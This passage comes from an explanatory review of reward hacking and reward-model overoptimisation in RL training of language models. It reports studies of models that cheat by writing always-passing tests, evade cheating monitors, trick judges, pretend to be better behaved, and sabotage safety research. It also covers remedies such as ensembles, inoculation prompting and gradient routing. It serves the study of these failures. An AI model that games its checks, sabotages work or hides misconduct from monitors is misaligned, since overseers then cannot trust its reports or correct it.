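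Better recall of the documents is a more serious rival explanation. Suppose a model follows the grader two times in three when it recalls the documents and ignores both parties when it doesn't. The gap rises from 7 points if it recalls them 20% of the time to 27 points if it recalls them 80% of the time, without any change in which party the model favours. The flat gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, since a model that weighs two parties equally has a gap of zero however well it recalls the documents. Højmark and colleagues considered several such explanations, including later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the trend. However, they studied only one training run, and recall of the documents remained low in some of their test environments.

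They are also unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone has implanted a belief. A gap of zero could then mean either that a model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to convince it.

Measurements inside models give some independent support. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. However, a model can be aware of a grader without pursuing its approval. Anthropic described most of the changes in Fable 5 as superficial changes to habits of style and presentation, and saw no serious increase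 in misbehaviour.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model rewarded for cheating may learn something broader than how to get high scores from its grader. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through either documents or prompt instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where cheating was possible.

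The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of unrelated misconduct. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better behaved than it was. When asked to help with safety research in a realistic coding setting, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. None of the training tasks had rewarded these behaviours.

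After ordinary RLHF safety training on chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working as an agent. A wider range of safety training prompts helped, as did preventing the cheating.

The most informative remedy, known as inoculation prompting, was to change the instructions during training. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat almost all the time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns from pretraining text to associate forbidden cheating with other bad conduct, so reinforcing the cheating also reinforces the character of someone who behaves badly in other ways. Cheating that the instructions permit does not imply such a character.

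This result supports Turner's view that a reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. Models with and without permission to cheat received similar rewards and cheated about as much, but they generalised very differently. The result is weaker evidence that models learn to pursue reward, because helping a malicious user brought them no reward. The grader gap increased in Redwood's models, which suggests that training on cheating can also encourage reward-seeking, but no experiment has measured both effects in the same model.

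The researchers also made the effect more likely by telling the model how to cheat and choosing tasks where cheating would work. Inoculation prompting is not a complete cure. Højmark and colleagues cite later work by Dubiński and others, who found that common remedies can leave misbehaviour that reappears in particular contexts. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

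### Measuring what makes a trait spread

To choose among such remedies, a developer needs to know why a trait is spreading. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on different models and training pipelines. They want to use these measurements to test arguments about reward-seeking and other traits, since those arguments have so far been mostly qualitative.

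This example shows why it is useful to separate the pressures. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and long answers succeed 60% of the time and short ones 40%. Reasoning about the grader appears in 15% of the long answers and 5% of the short ones, but makes no difference to success at either length. Answers with this reasoning succeed 55% of the time, compared with 49% for the rest, because a larger share of them are long. Training will therefore make the reasoning more common even though it doesn't help.

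If a model reasons about its grader more often only because the reward favours longer answers, the developer should stop the reward from favouring length. If the reasoning raises the success rate among answers of the same length, a better remedy would be a grader whose mistakes are harder to predict. Training on other tasks can also encourage this reasoning, because all the tasks change the same weights. Rewarding it in coding could make it more common in conversation, even if it was never rewarded there.

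### From task graders to preference models

The graders in these experiments mostly checked whether a model had completed a task, usually by running tests on its code. They were not models of human preferences. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. They suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most sensitive to what earns reward in conversation, and a model trained on coding to what earns it in code.

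A reward changes the weights in the same way whether it comes from a program or a preference model, so RLHF could also teach a model to pursue the reward itself. RLHF also applies one reward model to a huge variety of prompts, which could favour a general habit of working out what a rater would like. But while coding tasks often contain clues about what the grader will check, such as visible tests, conversations rarely do. Raters also tend to like much of what users want, so a model in training seldom has to choose between pleasing the rater and giving users what they want. Even sycophancy doesn't reveal which of these a model has learned to do, because flattery could be a habit, an attempt to please the user or an attempt to please the grader.

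Training a model by imitation doesn't reliably prevent it from learning to pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues made their grader-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b entirely by imitation, training it on transcripts in which the model treated the grader's approval as its goal. Training on demonstrations from a reward-seeking model could have the same effect by accident.

This may help reconcile the o3 results with Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini cheated about as often with and without its own reinforcement learning. The imitation data came from Gemini, so they may already have contained whatever habits or motives lead to cheating. The two studies also measured different things, and models with different motives can cheat equally often. Measuring the grader gap in both versions of Gemini would be a fairly easy way to find out whether reinforcement learning had changed the model's motives.

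A direct test on preference-trained models would start with a model that had imitated only human-written demonstrations. Researchers would train one branch with PPO against a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, and another to imitate the answers those people chose. At several points in each branch, they would train pairs of copies on documents that give them opposite beliefs about which features the reward model scores highly and which users want. The features should be harmless and common in conversation, such as whether an answer opens or closes with its conclusion. With a thousand answers from each copy, the sampling error on the difference between paired copies would be about 4 percentage points. Researchers would also need to repeat the training to see how much results vary between runs, and check how often each copy remembered the documents.

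If the gap grew with PPO but stayed flat with imitation, and both branches recalled the documents equally well, optimising preferences would be teaching the model to pursue its grader's approval. If the gap stayed near zero in both, the model's high scores would more likely come from learned habits. The researchers should then repeat the test with documents in which the reward model rewards reassurance but users want accuracy, because false reassurance could hurt people who asked for the truth, whereas moving a conclusion to please a grader does no harm.

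## Whether better reward signals can withstand stronger optimisation

Optimising a model to satisfy a grader does the most damage where the grader is wrong, so developers also try to improve the reward signal. Larger reward models and more comparison data delay the point at which further optimisation makes answers worse. Developers can also combine several reward models, retrain them as the policy changes, or replace them with another kind of grader. These methods have improved results in experiments, but a policy can still exploit errors that they miss.

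### Combining several reward models

Reward models that learn from the same comparisons make partly different mistakes, so an answer that fools one may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, scored each answer with five reward models. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean with a penalty for disagreement:

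mean − λ × (variance of the five scores)

Suppose that the five models score three answers to the same prompt, and that λ is 0.5:

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

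If only the first two answers were available, the mean would rank the bad one higher, while the minimum and the penalised mean would rank the good one higher. With all three available, every method selects the last answer, because none of them can distinguish an error shared by all the models from real quality.

Coste and colleagues copied Gao and colleagues' experimental design, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With best-of-n, taking the minimum or the penalised mean of several reward models' scores showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with single reward models, or about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. With PPO, both methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small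 KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

Random label errors are an easy case because they don't favour any particular kind of answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each language model. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but pairs from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

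The researchers also had to give the models a common zero point, because a model whose scores all ran high would never supply the minimum. They trained each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

Ensembles of reward models helped most when their members came from different pretraining runs. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the imitation-trained model 85.3% of the time on average, as scored by a larger reward model. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that started from the same pretrained network, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

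Several exploits survived in all the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. A model trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. The researchers suggest that disagreement among reward models is a good warning sign when answers resemble the training data, but that the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are very different from it.

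Adding more models doesn't solve this. Suppose that true quality and each model's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and that any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging k models multiplies the variance of the error by

0.5 + 0.5/k

If one reward model scores an answer 4 points above average, the answer is on average 2 points better than a typical one. If the mean score from five models is 4 points above average, the answer is on average 2.5 points better, and with an unlimited number of models this rises only to 2.67. If the models' errors were unrelated, it would be 3.33 with five models.

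Running five reward models also takes five times as much compute as running one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their weights into a single network. Averaging works for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, but would normally produce a useless model if the networks were unrelated. The method therefore can't combine models from different pretraining runs, which made the better ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. According to Montti in Search Engine Journal, Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that averaging doesn't remove every bias in the preference data.

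### Retraining on the policy's current answers

Reward models extrapolate badly to unfamiliar answers, so another remedy is to train them on those answers. The developer has people compare the current policy's answers, fits a new reward model to the comparisons and optimises the policy again.

The earlier example with three answers, in which the worst one scored highest because of its confident tone, shows why fresh comparisons help. The starting model gives that answer 2% of the time, so only about 2% of random pairs compare it with the best answer. After heavy optimisation, the policy gives it 86% of the time and the best answer 14%, so 24% of random pairs compare the two. The fresh comparisons therefore concentrate on the error the policy is exploiting. But if the raters also prefer the confident answer, the new reward model will repeat the error.

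Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a 410-million-parameter policy and even smaller reward models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels for 1,000 prompts. The reward models became more robust and the gold scores rose, but for most variants the gains diminished after three rounds, as Gao and colleagues' untested formula for retraining would suggest. Every variant still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after the fourth round.

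Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy each round from the imitation-trained model was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go. Policies that started elsewhere, such as from the previous round's policy, often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The models were very small. The gold model's labels were also correct by definition, so the experiment did not test the effect of mistakes that raters repeat in every round.

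*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes adapting the reward model continuously by giving it information from the policy's internal activations. In one of its examples, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The activations might make it possible to detect that a policy is apologising more and more, but someone still has to decide whether the apologies are appropriate.

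### Reasoning judges, rubrics and separate scores

A grader might also make fewer mistakes if it reasoned about an answer before scoring it. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, reasoning made graders more accurate on held-out comparisons, but this advantage shrank or reversed when policies were trained against them.

One possible explanation is that a policy can influence the judge's reasoning as well as its verdict, for example by supplying arguments for the judge to repeat. Hu and colleagues cite other experiments in which policies learned to cheat too subtly for a language-model judge to detect, or tricked the judge by impersonating it.

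Rubrics divide a grader's task into smaller questions. For a question about a medicine, the grader might check whether the answer gives the correct dose, names the main side effects and mentions alcohol. This makes a pleasant tone less likely to affect the score. But a policy earns no reward for a warning that the rubric omits, so it may drop the warning to make room for points that the rubric includes. It can also exploit the way the grader checks each item, as the model in *OPD Before RL* did by claiming that it had met the criteria.

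A single score can also hide a loss in one quality behind a gain in another. Umer and colleagues use a preference model that compares answers on three learned dimensions, which roughly correspond to contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity. Their method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning, divides the scores on each dimension by their spread within a group of eight answers before adding them across dimensions.

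Suppose padding an answer gains 10 points on a dimension where scores typically differ by 10, and loses 1 point on each of two dimensions where scores typically differ by 1. Padding then raises the raw total by 8. If each score is first divided by the typical difference on its dimension, padding gains 1 and loses 2, so training discourages it.

The method also monitors how much of the variation in scores comes from each dimension. If one dimension's share grows too far beyond its initial level, training gives that dimension less weight and tightens the KL penalty. After three passes through the training prompts, the policy had a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size, and its answers were shorter. After five passes, a version without the monitor was almost 9 points behind the version with it.

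These are large gains, though length control leaves the judge's other biases in place. The method also can't protect a quality that none of the dimensions measures. An exploit that raises all three dimensions together would increase the total without changing their shares, so the monitor wouldn't detect it. A monitor with a very low threshold can also flag real improvement, because that too can be concentrated on one dimension. The policy did worse with such a monitor than with none.

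### Checking correctness automatically

A program that checks answers gives no extra credit for lists or flattery. But Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that checking the final answer ignores how the model reached it, which can encourage guessing, invented reasoning and misuse of tools.

A model may also be able to interfere with the check. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on a puzzle in which it had to combine given whole numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model wrote one function containing its solution and another to test it, and earned the full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, removing the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier puzzle.

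After imitation training, the model cheated 4.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning with no safeguard raised this to more than half, mainly through tests that always passed. A hidden test that the model can't edit would prevent these tricks, and the researchers used one to measure them. But a hidden test covers only the cases its writer thought of, and for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, no program can check whether the result is kind.

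### Why accuracy is a poor guide to training results

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. That accuracy holds only for answers like those in the test. It also counts every correct ranking equally, regardless of the difference in scores, whereas training depends on the size of that difference.

The reinforcement learning step on a prompt is the average of (r(y) − average r) × ∇ log π(y) over the policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this step is at most

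(standard deviation of r) × (root-mean-square length of ∇ log π(y))

If a reward model scores all of a policy's answers between 0.50 and 0.51, it may rank every pair correctly, but the policy will learn very slowly. Noam Razin and colleagues proved in 2025 that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore produce worse results in a given amount of training than a less accurate one whose scores vary more. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since the same model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. GRPO usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, which restores the size of the policy's updates but also magnifies noise when the scores are nearly equal.

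RewardBench 2 found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark predicted best-of-n results well but PPO results less reliably, especially when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. The paper advises against simply picking the top-ranked reward model.

Even a perfect ranking of successes over failures can make one kind of failure more common. Suppose that a robot succeeds in 20% of its attempts, moves the wrong object in 10%, and achieves nothing in the rest. A reward model scores these outcomes 1, 0.7 and 0.1. With a penalty weight β of 0.5, the exponential formula gives:

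| Outcome | Score | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 1 | 20% | 54% |
| Wrong object | 0.7 | 10% | 15% |
| No progress | 0.1 | 70% | 31% |

*CriticHack* (2026) found this pattern in simulation and on a physical robot. The reward model separated successes from failures, and the success rate rose during training, but the robot also acted on the wrong object more often. The researchers could predict where this would happen by checking how the reward model scored the policy's own failures before training. They removed the problem by rescoring each attempt on edited images that showed every object not named in the instruction back in its original place.

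Correcting a known bias can also make other behaviour worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the reward model alone didn't cause the shift. The penalty may have encouraged the model to drop qualifications because they make answers longer.

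Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. The difference may appear only in the policy's answers after optimisation. None of the 30 published repair methods they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two policies against the repaired reward and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the policies' answers.

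### Removing what a model learns from detected cheating

Ward and colleagues reduced the reward on the number puzzle when a monitor detected cheating, but the monitor could detect only tests that always passed. The model stopped using those tests, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped. In about 26% of its answers, however, the model removed the rule about using each number once.

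An alternative called GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged and controls which parts of the network learn from each answer. It freezes the original network and adds two sets of new neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to remove after training. An answer that the monitor flags as cheating updates only the neurons that will be removed, while every other answer updates both sets. The model earns no extra reward for avoiding detection, so training doesn't directly teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

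On the puzzle, the model cheated in up to 38% of its answers before the removal and almost never afterwards. In a version where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When the researchers let every answer update both sets and then removed one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so most of the reduction came from directing the updates. Training with prompts that permitted cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

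The kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect never became common. The researchers suggest that a model which already gets full reward from a detectable trick has little to gain from finding another. In some smaller experiments, the model did use undetectable tricks throughout training, and removing the neurons still suppressed them, but the evidence about why is weak.

Undetected cheating can survive if it depends on something different from the cheating that the monitor flags, because learning it then also changes the neurons that the developer keeps. Useful skills can end up in the discarded neurons. If the model starts cheating in every answer, there are no honest solutions to reinforce.

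The largest model that Ward and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning had 8 billion parameters. It gave single answers, and the monitor was a simple rule. They also chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail. They used imitation instead to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Half of the training examples involved cheating, and a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it never cheated on 99 test tasks, whereas a model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30% of them. Without such a prompt, models trained with most methods cheated little, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers trained only one model per method.

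The method also needs some examples of cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version that needs no labelled cheating from the training run and suppressed about 63% of the cheating. The lack of tests on larger models matters because, according to Anthropic, reward hacking becomes harder to monitor and reduce as models advance.

### Measuring quality as optimisation increases

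A fair comparison would start several policies from the same imitation-trained model and optimise each against a different signal, such as a single reward model, the lowest score from five separately pretrained reward models, a reward model retrained every round, a reasoning judge, or a rubric. Each signal should use the same number of human judgements, since the retrained model might otherwise do better by using more data. Another policy could train with GRAFT and a monitor that detects only some known exploits.

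Each policy would then go through the same kind of blind test that a single reward model needs. Independent experts would compare its saved versions, including some from well past the usual stopping point, with the starting model. They would also read many answers from the same policy together to catch repeated openings or formats. Testing eight saved versions of each of six policies, with 1,000 comparisons per version, would require 48,000 expert judgements, so the researchers might begin with versions from the middle and end of each run.

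The main result would be a curve of expert-judged quality for each signal. If the ensemble's curve peaked later and higher than the single reward model's, errors that the ensemble's members did not share would have caused much of the damage. If quality kept rising with retraining at the point where it began to fall with the ensemble, the remaining problem would have been answers unfamiliar to the reward models. If both curves fell while ordinary raters' approval continued to rise, the raters' own mistakes would be the likely cause, and the developer would need better judgements before optimising further.
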